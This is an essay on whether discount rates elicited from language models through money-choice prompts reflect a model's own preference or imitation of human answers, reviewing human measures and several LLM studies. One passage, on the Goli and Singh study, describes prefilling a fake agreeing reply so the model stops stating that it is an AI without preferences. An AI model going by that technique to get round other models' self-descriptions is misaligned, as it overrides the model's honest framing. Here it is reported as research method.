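# Do discount rates elicited by text prompts measure a preference of a language model?

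## How discount rates are measured in people and put to language models

An intertemporal choice is a choice between options that differ in size and in when they arrive, such as $55 today or $75 in two months. Most people want a larger reward if they have to wait for it. The discount rate is the rate at which a reward loses value to the chooser as the delay grows, and it is yearly unless another unit is stated. Economists use discount rates to explain saving and borrowing, and psychologists use them to study impulsiveness and addiction.

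Nobody can observe a discount rate directly, so researchers ask people to choose between less money sooner and more money later, and calculate the rate from their choices. They now put the same questions to language models and report the results as the models' discount rates. An elicited rate is the rate computed from a model's answers to prompts, with no assumption about what it measures.

### Three discount functions

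A discount function gives the present value V of an amount A that arrives after a delay. Cheung (2024), in *Time Preference*, an overview of the field for social scientists, describes three of them. The traditional one in economics is exponential:

V = A × δ^t

Here t is the delay in years and δ (delta) is the discount factor for one year, the present value of one unit received a year from now. If δ is 0.9, then $100 is worth $90 today if it arrives in one year and $81 if it arrives in two. The yearly discount rate is r = 1/δ − 1, or about 11% here. Each year of delay reduces the value by the same proportion, so an exponential chooser never changes their mind about two dated rewards just because time has passed.

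Psychologists mostly prefer the hyperbolic function:

V = A / (1 + kD)

D is the delay in days, and k sets how steeply value falls. A higher k means less patience. Under this function, value drops quickly over the first days and weeks and more slowly after that, so a person's preference between two payments can reverse as the payments get closer. To someone with k = 0.01, $75 in 61 days is worth 75/1.61, or $46.58, so they take $55 today instead. If both payments come a year later, the $55 is worth $11.83 and the $75 is worth $14.26, so the same person would rather wait. After that year, when the $55 is available immediately, they will prefer it again.

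Behavioural economists usually get this kind of reversal from a simpler change to the exponential function, which they call quasi-hyperbolic, present-biased or beta-delta discounting:

V = A for a reward today, and V = β × δ^t × A for any later reward

The new symbol β (beta) is a factor between 0 and 1 that multiplies the value of any delayed payment once, however long the delay. With β = 0.7 and δ = 0.95, $120 in a year is worth $79.80 now, less than $100 today. If both payments are moved a year later, the $120 is worth more than the $100, at $75.81 to $66.50. When β equals 1, the function is exponential again.

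The choice of function affects what a study can find. Cheung points out that exponential discounting can describe people who are more or less far-sighted in general, but not temptation or failures of self-control. An experiment that uses only one pair of dates cannot distinguish the three functions, because each can fit a single trade-off perfectly.

### From choices to a rate

Researchers usually look for the indifference point, the later amount that the chooser values as much as a given sooner amount. Economists commonly find it with a price list, also called a choice list. This is an ordered set of choices in which the dates and one amount stay fixed while the other amount changes from row to row. SRDC's *Choices*, a question booklet from a Canadian social research organisation, opens with a choice between $75 tomorrow and $75.31 a month after that. The extra 31 cents is a month's interest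 on $75 in a savings account at 5% a year.

Suppose the later amount increases down the list, and someone takes the $75 when the later amount is $78 or less but agrees to wait for $79. Their indifference point is between $78 and $79, and researchers often use the midpoint, $78.50. That is a return of 4.7% for one month, or about 73% a year compounded monthly. This calculation assumes that each extra dollar is worth as much to the person as the last.

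Psychologists more often use the 27-item questionnaire that Kris Kirby and colleagues developed in the 1990s. PhenX's *Monetary-Choice Questionnaire*, a version from a public library of research measures, prints all 27 items with the k at which a person would be indifferent on each. Item 2 is a choice between $55 today and $75 in 61 days. Indifference means that the two have the same present value, so 55 = 75/(1 + 61k), and therefore

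k = (75/55 − 1)/61 = 0.3636/61 ≈ 0.006 per day

which matches the value of .0060 that PhenX lists. Someone who takes the $55 has a k above 0.006, and someone who waits has a k below it.

One such answer narrows the range of possible k only a little, so the questionnaire has nine levels of k with three items at each. The table shows one item per level and the choices of a person whose k is 0.0098.

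| Item | k at indifference | Value today of the later sum, if k = 0.0098 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $54 today or $55 in 117 days | .00016 | $25.60 | today |
| $47 today or $50 in 160 days | .00040 | $19.50 | today |
| $54 today or $60 in 111 days | .0010 | $28.70 | today |
| $49 today or $60 in 89 days | .0025 | $32.00 | today |
| $55 today or $75 in 61 days | .0060 | $46.90 | today |
| $54 today or $80 in 30 days | .016 | $61.80 | later |
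| $41 today or $75 in 20 days | .041 | $62.70 | later |
| $33 today or $80 in 14 days | .10 | $70.30 | later |
| $31 today or $85 in 7 days | .25 | $79.50 | later |

The scorer uses only the last column. The switch falls between 0.0060 and 0.016, and the estimate of k is the geometric mean of the two, 0.0098. If the answers do not switch cleanly, the scorer picks the k that fits the most answers. Someone who always waits gets the lowest value on the scale, 0.00016, and someone who never waits gets the highest, 0.25, though their actual discount rates may lie far outside that range.

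A k per day does not convert neatly into a rate per year. If a person is exactly indifferent between the options in item 2, the hyperbolic function implies that a dollar due in a year is worth 31 cents to them. The exponential function implies about 16 cents, a yearly discount rate of about 540%, from the same choice over a two-month delay. Anyone comparing rates from different studies needs to know which function each study assumed.

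### Noisy answers

Real respondents slip, hesitate and contradict themselves, particularly on items close to their indifference point. A random utility model builds this in. It treats each option's appeal as its present value plus a random error, and assumes that the respondent takes whichever total is larger at that moment. With a standard assumption about the shape of the errors (that they follow the Gumbel, or extreme value, distribution), the probability of choosing the later option is

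P(later) = 1 / (1 + exp(−κ(V_L − V_S)))

V_L and V_S are the present values of the later and the sooner option, and κ (kappa) is a scale parameter for how closely choices follow value. For the person in the table, waiting on item 2 means giving up $55 for something worth $46.90. They will almost never wait if κ is 1, about 31% of the time if κ is 0.1, and half the time if κ is 0.

The researcher then searches for the values of k and κ that make the recorded answers most probable. This is better than counting switches because it separates impatience from noise. If a respondent answers at random, hand-scoring can still give a plausible k in the middle of the range, whereas a fitted model would show κ near zero and a k that the data barely constrain.

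Researchers already fit models of this kind to language models. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) estimates a scale parameter and a measure of risk aversion from choices between investment portfolios. It finds risk aversion in every language model tested, though to very different degrees. Those choices involve risk rather than delay, but the same method works for delay when a discount function is used to calculate the present values.

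### What supports the number in people

A person's measured discount rate is moderately stable over time. In *How Well Do Laboratory-Derived Estimates of Time Preference Predict Real-World Behaviors?*, Bartels, Li and Bharti (2023) gave 1,308 people in the United States 12 money choices twice, about four and a half months apart, and scored each person by how often they chose to wait. The two scores correlated at 0.70, where 1 would mean a perfect match and 0 no relation. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Test-Retest Reliability and Stability* (2024) pools 30 publications on discounting and reports a similar figure, 0.67. *Reliability assessment of temporal discounting measures in virtual reality environments* reports that the Kirby questionnaire's designers obtained retest figures of 0.77 after five weeks and 0.71 after a year.

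The link with behaviour outside the questionnaire is weaker. Bartels and colleagues also asked their participants about 36 behaviours with delayed consequences. More patient people were somewhat more likely to have accumulated wealth (a correlation of 0.24), to save a large share of their income (0.15) and not to use tobacco (0.12). For avoiding recreational drugs, the correlation was 0.05, too small to distinguish from chance. A correlation of 0.15 accounts for about 2% of the variation in saving, which is too little to predict one person's savings from their answers. The strongest of the 36 correlations was 0.31, for paying off the credit card in full each month, and the median was 0.07. An earlier study of 555 people, *Individual Laboratory-Measured Discount Rates Predict Field Behavior*, found similar correlations, none above 0.28 for any single behaviour and between 0.09 and 0.38 for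 bundles of behaviours.

The questionnaire shows a large difference between people dependent on heroin and people who do not use drugs. Kirby and colleagues found a k of about 0.025 in the first group and about 0.013 in the second, according to Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026). However, a similar set of money choices barely predicts casual drug use in a general sample.

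The evidence for the human measure is respectable but modest, and Bartels and colleagues note that money choices also reflect things other than patience, such as how much cash someone has now. The same person gives similar answers months later, and those answers can be compared with the person's bank balance and whether they smoke. This evidence is about people and does not automatically apply to a language model that answers the same items.

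### How a language model answers

A text-only model reads a prompt and returns text, and receives none of the rewards the prompt describes. Given the text so far, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. A program then picks a token, adds it to the text, and runs the model again to get the next one.

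There are two common ways of picking. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws at random according to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature (T) makes the draw more or less adventurous. If only the two answers "now" and "later" are in play, and z stands for a token's logit, the chance of "later" is

P(later) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(z_later − z_now)/T))

This formula has the same form as the random utility model above, with the gap between two logits in place of the gap between two present values. The resemblance alone is no evidence that the language model values anything, because the formula holds for any pair of tokens, including "heads" and "tails" in a prompt about a coin. The formula does show that the experimenter can control some of the noise by setting the temperature. When the logit for "later" is higher by one, the model outputs "later" 73% of the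 time at a temperature of 1, 88% of the time at a temperature of 0.5, and every time under greedy decoding.

A model's logits result from its training, which has two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text, most of it written by people. This produces a base model. If a base model receives a Kirby item, it might well continue with another Kirby item, since that is what usually follows one in a document. Developers then post-train the model with example dialogues, ratings of its answers and other feedback until it responds as a helpful assistant. The assistant is a persona, a character that the model adopts because of its training or its prompt, and a line in the prompt can replace it with another persona. Most of the models that researchers question about money are post-trained.

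A language model also has no access to earlier prompts or its answers to them unless someone includes them in the new prompt. A person filling in the 27-item Kirby questionnaire can look back at item 2 while answering item 10, but a model that gets each item in a separate prompt cannot. Any consistency between its answers has to come from the fixed network and the wording of the prompts.

The experiment by Rios-Sialer and colleagues shows how this works in practice. They put the Kirby items to two models from the Qwen3 family, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, with greedy decoding. An opening instruction cast the model as a 35-year-old with a steady job and average finances. In one version of the test the model had to reply with a single word, "now" or "later", and in another it could reason briefly first. A prompt along these lines might read:

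> You are a 35-year-old adult with a stable job. Would you prefer $55 today, or $75 in 61 days? Reply with one word: now or later.

They also searched for the dollar amount at which the model's answer flipped. For each item, they kept the sooner amount and the delay fixed and varied the later amount in up to 20 steps, which would be tedious for a human subject. Some economists distrust designs that adapt to people's earlier answers, because a participant could feign impatience early on to get better offers later. A model that is shown each offer in isolation can't do this, because it has no record of earlier offers.

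Other studies word the question differently. In *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2026), the prompt comes from a user who is offered one sum now or another after a delay, and who asks, "What should I choose?" On its face this is a request for advice, unlike the Kirby wording, which asks for a preference. The experiment combines eight ratios of later to sooner money with 12 delays, and repeats every combination at eight scales to separate the effect of the ratio from the effect of the particular dollar figures. This makes 768 answers per condition.

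Not every study computes a discount rate. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) uses later amounts near $25, $55 and $85 and reports the share of trials in which a model picks the later amount. This share depends on the delays and amounts the researchers chose, so it can be used to rank models on the same set of questions, but it can't be converted into a discount rate k without further modelling.

Language models can also answer price lists. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) reproduces a model's answers to a list that offers 20 cents in four weeks or a shrinking amount in one week. The model chose the earlier payment from 20 cents down to 17 and switched to the later one at 16. If we take 16.5 cents as the point of indifference, the hyperbolic formula gives a k of about 0.011 per day, close to the 0.013 of Kirby's drug-free group. The model explained its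 switch by referring to how people commonly trade off time and value.

### Stated and revealed preference

The model's choice was hypothetical, since it never received the 20 cents it chose to wait for. Economists distinguish stated preferences, inferred from what a respondent says about described options, from revealed preferences, inferred from choices whose outcomes the chooser then gets or carries out. The SRDC booklet is meant to measure revealed preferences. A random draw can select one of the participant's decisions, and the participant then receives the money by cheque on the promised date, which gives people a reason to answer truthfully. Psychologists generally accept hypothetical choices.

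For people, it may not matter much whether the rewards are real or hypothetical. Cheung cites one meta-analysis that finds no effect of hypothetical rewards on measured impatience and another that finds none on present bias, although he still advises economists to pay participants where they can. Researchers could make this comparison only because people can do both versions of the task. A text-only model can do only the hypothetical version, because it has no account to receive the money and the four weeks between the question and the reward do not pass for it. Its answers to money questions are therefore at most stated preferences, and may not be preferences at all. A model that works as an agent, with tools and a task to finish, can carry out some of its choices, and those actions are a separate source of evidence.

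When the respondent only reads and writes text, a discount rate could measure several things. It could measure a preference of the model, meaning a lasting disposition to rank sooner and later outcomes that also affects what the model does elsewhere. It could reflect imitation of human answers, in which case it describes the people whose writing the model learned from, or the character that the prompt set up. A more sceptical view is that the rate measures nothing, because a system that never receives or waits for a reward has nothing to discount. The rate could also measure a tendency in the model's advice to favour sooner or later outcomes, which matters for the people who follow that advice whether or not the model prefers anything.

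## The elicited rate as a preference of the model

On the most ambitious reading, an elicited rate measures the model's own patience, as the Kirby questionnaire is supposed to measure a person's. This reading assumes that a language model can have preferences. Several leading philosophical accounts require less for that than one might expect.

### Preference as a disposition to choose

Dispositionalists hold that to want something is to tend to act, think or feel in certain ways. In the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's version, to desire an outcome is to tend to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) call such accounts narrow because they don't mention conscious experience. Wide accounts do. One example is the hedonic theory of desire, which holds that people want something if they tend to feel pleasure when what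 they want seems to be the case. If that theory is right and language models feel nothing, then they want nothing, and no discount rate could be a preference of theirs.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think the pleasure requirement is a mistake. They can conceive of someone who wants to do their duty but takes no pleasure in it. They also point out that if advanced aliens contacted us, we could plausibly tell that they had beliefs and desires while still wondering whether they were conscious.

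Interpretationists such as Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett reach a similar position by a different argument. For Dennett, a system has beliefs and desires if we can predict its behaviour well by treating it as a rational agent that has them. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) emphasise in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* that this doesn't require consciousness either. Dennett adds that attributing beliefs and desires must explain the system better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact would. This answers the worry that the test is so easy that even a thermometer might pass, because we can explain a thermometer's readings without attributing desires to it.

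Some experimenters now work with this thin notion. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, use "preference" for a stable disposition to choose one thing over another and take no position on whether models have experiences. Applied to discounting, the argument runs as follows:

1. To prefer one option to another is to be stably disposed to choose it.
2. Answering a forced-choice question in text is a way of choosing.
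3. A language model's answers to such questions are stable. They stay much the same when the wording or the order of the options changes, and they fit a single ranking.
4. Its answers about dated sums of money are stable too, and a discount function summarises them.
5. Therefore the discount rate describes a preference of the model.

Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, defend the idea that producing text can count as acting. Much human action now takes place in text, and they see no reason why a person who could act only by writing would lack beliefs and desires. They are much less sure that a model's answers are stable, since small changes to a question can change the answer a lot. They consider this potentially the most serious threat to the idea that language models have desires.

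Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two ways a model might have desires even though its answers vary. Each conversation may produce a separate agent with its own desires, or one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, may lie behind all the answers. Neither gives much support to treating the elicited discount rate as the model's preference. If every prompt produces a new agent, a rate computed from hundreds of separate prompts is an average over hundreds of agents. If the underlying goal is to please the user, the answers are evidence of that goal, and the model might have no attitude to delay at all. Goldstein and Levinstein leave open whether the model has desires. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini are more confident, but their main case concerns agents that keep written records of their goals and plans, which a model answering one isolated question does not have.

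So the argument depends mostly on whether the answers really are stable, which researchers can test.

### A single ranking of 500 outcomes

The best-known evidence comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, from receiving a kayak to a 10% fall in global poverty, and asked 23 language models (18 open and 5 proprietary) to choose between pairs of them. Each prompt described two outcomes, asked which "implied state of the world" the model would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They showed each pair in both orders and usually repeated each prompt ten times. Because 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, they tested only some of them, using an algorithm that kept selecting pairs that looked closely matched or included outcomes with few comparisons so far.

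They summarised the answers with a Thurstonian model, a relative of the random utility model described earlier. It gives each outcome x a utility that varies from one occasion to the next along a bell curve, with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x). The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If x has a mean utility of 1, y has a mean of 0, and both have a variance of 0.5, the model should choose x 84% of the time. The experimenters found the means and variances that best matched the recorded choices, and then checked whether these predicted choices they had held back.

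The predictions became more accurate as models became larger and more capable. Larger models also produced fewer preference cycles, in which a model chooses x over y, y over z, and z over x. Flipping a coin for every pair would produce a cycle in 25% of triples. The largest models produced cycles in less than 1% of triples.

This held across different wordings. Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, rephrased the question, relabelled the options, and placed the questions after long stretches of software code. The utilities from the different versions correlated strongly in GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the two OpenAI models they tested this way. The researchers also asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire at a certain museum. The largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of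 the time.

The order of the options did matter in close cases. Offered $3,000 or a car, GPT-4o answered "A" whichever option came first. In both orders, it chose $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues interpret "always A" as a learned way of expressing indifference, and support this by showing that averaging over the two orders makes the utilities fit better. But a bias towards the letter A would also determine the answer when the options were close in value, and averaging would cancel it out too. The averaged ranking is usable on either interpretation, though the range of sums over which the letter determines the answer could be wide. For GPT-4o and the car, that range lay somewhere between $1,000 and $10,000.

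### The discounting test

The same paper tests discounting. The model chooses between $1,000 now and $500 to $30,000 after a delay of 1 to 60 months.

For each delay, Mazeika and colleagues fit a logistic function, an S-shaped curve that relates the multiplier to the probability of waiting. The indifference point is where this curve crosses 50%. If it crosses at a multiplier of 1.25 for a delay of 12 months, the model treats $1,250 in a year as equal to $1,000 now. A dollar in a year is then worth 1/1.25 dollars, or 80 cents, now. Repeating this for every delay gives a series of present values, which they call the empirical discount curve.

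They then fit an exponential and a hyperbolic function to that curve and compare the average size of the errors. The two functions diverge at long delays. If a dollar in one year is worth 80 cents, the exponential function implies 33 cents for a dollar in five years, and the hyperbolic function implies 44.

GPT-4o's curve was close to hyperbolic, and the exponential function fitted it poorly. Across models, the hyperbolic fit improved and the exponential fit got worse as capability increased, as measured by scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. This is encouraging for someone who thinks the rate is a preference, because the more capable models followed a recognisable discount function more closely without being told to follow one.

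The main analysis leaves out models whose answers did not produce a consistent discount curve. This is reasonable for comparing curves, since these models have none to fit, but it is a problem for showing that language models have time preferences, because the excluded models are evidence against that claim. The trend with capability therefore describes only the models that produced consistent curves.

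The comparison also covers only two functions and omits the quasi-hyperbolic one. Because the sooner payment was always immediate, the experiment could not test for the preference reversals that hyperbolic discounting predicts.

### Hyperbolic discounting and the weight of the future

Mazeika and colleagues also write that the hyperbolic form gives more weight to long-term outcomes. They conclude from its appearance in larger models that these models "place considerable weight on future value," which doesn't follow.

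The hyperbolic curve in the example above gives a higher value after five years than the exponential one, but the two were chosen to agree at one year. How much a chooser cares about the future depends on the curve's steepness as well as its shape, and a hyperbolic chooser can be extremely impatient.

With a k of 0.013 per day, the average for the drug-free group in Kirby's study, a hyperbolic chooser values $1,000 in five years at about $40 today. An exponential chooser with a discount rate of 5% a year would value the same payment at $784. The hyperbolic chooser gives more weight to the future than the exponential one only for payments more than about 132 years away, and the experiment stopped at five years.

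The indifference points would show directly whether a model puts considerable weight on the future. A model that accepts $1,500 in five years instead of $1,000 now does, and one that requires $25,000 does not, whichever function fits better. The discussion in *Utility Engineering* covers the shape of the curves but gives no value of k or yearly rate to support the claim about weight.

### Whose preference a good fit describes

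A good fit shows that the answers have a pattern, but many patterns don't come from preferences. A program that always chose the option with more letters, for example, would never produce a cycle of strict choices. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked seven open-weight models to compare pairs of items on four topics, including which of two American cities has the larger population. On the city question, a single ordering was enough to describe the answers of both Google models in the study, Gemma 3 and Gemma 4. This isn't evidence that the models prefer Chicago to Boise, because their ranking is consistent as a result of facts they have learned about cities.

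The same could be true of the 500 outcomes. People broadly agree that an asteroid disaster is worse than not getting a kayak, and a model that has learned these common judgments would rank the outcomes consistently too. Mazeika and colleagues argue that the rankings are too systematic for the models to be merely repeating biases in their training data. But they also find that different models' utilities become more alike as the models become more capable, and suggest overlapping training data as a cause.

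Hyperbolic discounting is even weaker evidence on this point because, as Mazeika and colleagues note, people discount hyperbolically. A model that imitated human answers would be expected to do the same. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, the model that switched at 16 cents even named hyperbolic discounting when it explained its choices. If anything, the hyperbolic shape slightly favours imitation, because a time preference of the model's own would not have to be hyperbolic.

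A dispositionalist can reply that it doesn't matter where a disposition came from. People get much of their patience or impatience from their parents and their surroundings, and it is still theirs. If a model learned from human writing to choose as if a dollar in a year were worth 80 cents today, and reliably chooses that way, on this account it has that preference.

That reply seems right as far as it goes, but it makes the answer depend on how reliable the disposition is, and the prompt can change the disposition.

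Mazeika and colleagues put the same kind of question to Meta's Llama 3.3 70B after telling it that it was a particular American politician. The utilities it produced as Bernie Sanders correlated at 0.98 with those it produced as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and at 0.13 with those it produced as Donald Trump. One network can therefore produce several well-organised and very different sets of utilities. Defenders of the preference view can still say that the answers given without any such instruction belong to the model's default persona, the assistant, but this is a narrower claim than saying they belong to the model.

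### Results on newer models

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeats the finding about coherence on seven more recent models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini. It fits utilities to the models' choices about religions, animals, countries and policies. The utilities predicted 94.4% of held-back choices on average and at least 88.9% in every case, and the choices passed checks for transitivity.

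Wang and colleagues found the same trend with capability in 20 models, using choices between tasks that the models then had to carry out or begin. When the options were questions to answer, more capable models produced fewer cycles (a correlation of −0.67) and had stronger preferences (0.51). When the options were professional tasks, more capable models again had stronger preferences, but the evidence that they produced fewer cycles was weaker. After they excluded models with a strong bias towards one position, the correlation was only −0.25, too weak to distinguish from chance.

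Neither study repeated the discounting test, and models have done less well on harder tests of coherence. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026), a response to *Utility Engineering*, argues that it is easy to fit a utility function to a fixed set of choices, and that real values should carry over to new cases. For example, a model that chooses A over B should also choose an improved version of A over B.

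They took outcomes from the original set and wrote a ladder of seven versions of each, from least to most attractive. After checking the versions with another language model, they kept 100 ladders and compared every version with 30 fixed alternatives, 20 times each. A ladder passed against an alternative if the model never chose a better version less often than a worse one. The table shows how often ladders passed.

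| Model | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Every model did better when it reasoned before answering. Larger models did not consistently do better, since the mid-sized model did best. A model passes the test automatically if it always or never chooses the ladder's outcome. The test is otherwise strict, because one small dip anywhere in the seven steps counts as a failure. Even so, failure rates of 26% to 75% are hard to reconcile with a single stable set of values producing the answers.

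A similar test applies to discounting. A model that would wait two months for $75 should also wait two months for $80, and should not become more willing to wait as the delay grows. *Sparks of Rationality* plots the fitted probability of waiting against the delay and the extra money on offer. For most of the models it tests, including several that reason before answering, the probability does not show the steady rise with money and fall with delay that discounting predicts. This is the most direct evidence against the premise that answers about money paid at different dates are stable, although it comes from different models and questions from those in *Utility Engineering*.

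Inconsistent answers also may not be random noise around one ranking. Chawla and colleagues found more inconsistency than a single ranking with equal noise on every item could explain, even with the wording and order held fixed. Their test doesn't quite rule out the Thurstonian model in *Utility Engineering*, which allows some outcomes to be noisier than others and so permits some of the violations they count. But the Thurstonian model cannot produce a true cycle in the underlying probabilities, and they report an example of one. Asked whom a runaway car should hit, OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS 20B tended to select a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but strongly tended to select the old woman over the athlete.

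In many cases, a mixture of several rankings predicted the answers better than a single ranking. If the same holds for choices about money, a single discount rate could be misleading. A model that answered like a very patient person half the time and a very impatient one the other half would get a k somewhere in between that described neither pattern.

Results from other domains are also mixed. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tested five models on 12 sets of moral choices. A single ranking of principles fitted 60% of the resulting sets of answers, but no model was transitive on all 12. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) reports that, for each of six models, no single utility function fits the numerical answers to different kinds of question.

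The evidence for a preference is stronger for financial risk. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* finds that 12 models rank investments with almost perfect consistency. But moving an option to a different position, or adding a clearly worse third option, can change how strongly a model favours one investment over another. This rarely changes the choice when one option is much better, and it matters most when the two are close. A discount rate is calculated from indifference points, where the model favours neither option. A model could therefore rank most dated payments consistently and still give a discount rate that changes with the layout of the question.

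## The elicited rate as an imitation of human answers

Language models learn from text that includes surveys, economics papers and a lot of advice about money. When a prompt offers a choice between $55 today and $75 in 61 days, the model may just be predicting what a respondent would answer.

Human writing is the most obvious source of the pattern. One researcher told Fortune (2026) that, as far as he knew, nobody in a lab trains models to prefer a smaller reward now to a larger one later. People often have this preference and write about it. But dispositionalists argue that a disposition learned from people could still be the model's own, so the imitation view also requires that no lasting disposition produces the answers.

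### The role-play account

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) defend that claim in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*. They explain that to make a chatbot from a base model, the developer writes an opening that announces a dialogue and describes a helpful assistant, adds a few sample exchanges, and then inserts the user's question. The model writes the most plausible continuation, which is what the character would be likely to say. The user's messages then add to the description or override it, which can change the character.

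Shanahan and colleagues call the characters simulacra. They call the base model, together with the program that samples from it, the simulator. A simulacrum can appear to have preferences if the model convincingly plays a character who has them. The simulator has no preferences, "not even simulated versions". In their view, a chatbot is "role-play all the way down", with no true voice underneath the characters.

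Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of 20 questions. A human player thinks of an object and sticks to it, but a model only makes each answer fit the earlier ones, without committing to an object. If the user gives up, asks for the object, and then regenerates the reply, the model will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well. They think the model's character works the same way. Many characters are compatible with the start of a conversation, and each new line rules some of them out.

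If that is right, a model's answer to a single Kirby item does not reflect one particular k. Some of the respondents who might plausibly be answering would wait for the $75, and others would take the $55. An accurate imitator, sampled at a temperature of 1, would choose "later" about as often as those respondents do. A researcher who fitted a random utility model to its answers would then mistake disagreement among the many respondents being imitated for noise in one respondent's choices.

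A researcher could test this by presenting all 27 items in one conversation, with the earlier answers still visible. The answers should converge on one k, and in a fresh conversation they might converge on another. The researcher would have to sample the answers, because greedy decoding would hide this variation.

However, Shanahan and colleagues write mainly about base models. A post-trained model has one default character, so it is harder to rule out that something stable lies behind its answers.

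### Which entity would hold the preference

If there is a preference, it must belong to something. According to *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026), Long, Sebo and colleagues distinguish models, personas and instances as candidates in *Studying AI Welfare Empirically* (2026). Beckmann and Butlin discuss the options in detail in *Where is the Mind?* (2026).

The model itself is the function defined by its architecture and its weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. The philosopher David Chalmers rejects this function as the holder of beliefs and desires. It is abstract and doesn't change during a conversation, and the same weights produce such different behaviour in different contexts that no single set of beliefs and desires describes it. A discount rate that belonged to the weights would have to stay the same whichever character the prompt called for. The hardware is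 a poor candidate too, because one server can process many conversations at once and one conversation can move between servers.

Another candidate is the model as it runs in a single conversation, which philosophers call a virtual instance. Jonathan Birch objects that hardly anything except the transcript connects one step of a conversation to the next. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the attention mechanism, which lets a model draw on its processing of earlier tokens, carries far more than the transcript does. They cite an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". An internal representation of "rabbit" became active before Claude began the second line and influenced the words leading up to the rhyme. This representation was something like an intention that lasted for several words.

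Under this candidate, a rate computed from separate prompts would be an average over many instances. The idea that each conversation produces a separate agent has the same problem, as noted earlier.

A persona could last longer. Beckmann and Butlin define personas as stable profiles of dispositions that an observer can recognise on another occasion. They draw on the persona selection model of Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, in which pretraining gives a model many characters and post-training makes it strongly favour the helpful assistant. A model should behave more consistently while it keeps to one persona than it does across all contexts.

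Beckmann and Butlin identify three candidates for which entity, if any, counts as a mind: the virtual instance, the persona within one conversation, and the persona across all of a model's conversations. Only the last would justify combining hundreds of separate answers into one discount rate.

### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as survey participants

Goli and Singh (2023), in *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?*, tested whether GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could stand in for people in market research. OpenAI has long since replaced both models, so the numbers are mainly of historical interest, but the design is still worth understanding because it makes role-play part of the question.

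Goli and Singh's prompt told the model to assume that it was a survey participant paid in "tokens", an invented currency. The model sometimes replied that it was an AI and had no preferences. To prevent this, they edited the chat history so that the opening instruction was followed by a ready-made reply in which the model agreed to take part. They then asked the question. Every choice they recorded therefore came from a conversation in which the model appeared to have already accepted the role.

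Each question offered a choice between 1,000 tokens in a month and a larger amount later. The extra wait took nine values, from one month to three years, and the yearly interest rate took seven, from 5% to 200%. For an extra wait of one year, the later amount ranged from 1,050 to 3,000 tokens. Goli and Singh asked every combination in 22 languages, 100 times with GPT-3.5 and 10 times with GPT-4, and reversed the order of the options half the time.

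GPT-3.5 chose the later amount 22% of the time, and this share barely changed as the interest rate rose from 5% to 200%. The model could compare amounts to some extent, since it picked the larger one 74% of the time when both arrived on the same date. No standard discount function fits choices that respond so little to the interest rate, so Goli and Singh did not estimate a discount rate for GPT-3.5.

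GPT-4 did respond to the interest rate. To estimate its discount rate, they used a random utility model that depends on the ratio of the present values instead of the difference:

P(sooner) = V_S^(1/μ) / (V_S^(1/μ) + V_L^(1/μ))

V_S and V_L are the present values of the two options under exponential discounting, and μ (mu) measures noise, so unlike κ it is higher when choices are more random. Suppose the yearly discount rate is 200%. Then 2,000 tokens paid a year after the first payment date are worth 667 tokens on that date. If μ is 0.5, the model chooses the sooner 1,000 tokens 69% of the time.

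The table gives the 95% confidence intervals for GPT-4's yearly discount rate, with the languages pooled into two groups.

| Prompt | Languages with weak future tense | Languages with strong future tense |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 172% to 195% | 195% to 221% |
| Reasoning first | 121% to 137% | 130% to 147% |

The two groups differ in how their grammar treats the future. A German speaker can use the present tense to talk about the future, as in "Ich gehe morgen ins Kino", literally "I go to the cinema tomorrow". English usually needs "will" or "going to". Goli and Singh cite research that finds that speakers of languages like German save and plan more. One proposed explanation is that the future feels closer to people whose grammar doesn't set it apart from the present.

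GPT-4's rates differ in the same direction. Imitation could explain this, because a model that continues German text should give more patient answers if people who write in German are more patient on average. But the evidence is weak. The intervals overlap when GPT-4 reasons first, and the ranking of the 22 languages changed a lot between the two models and between the two kinds of prompt. A model that had learned real differences between speakers should have produced a steadier ranking. GPT also translated the prompts, so differences in translation may explain part of the differences between languages.

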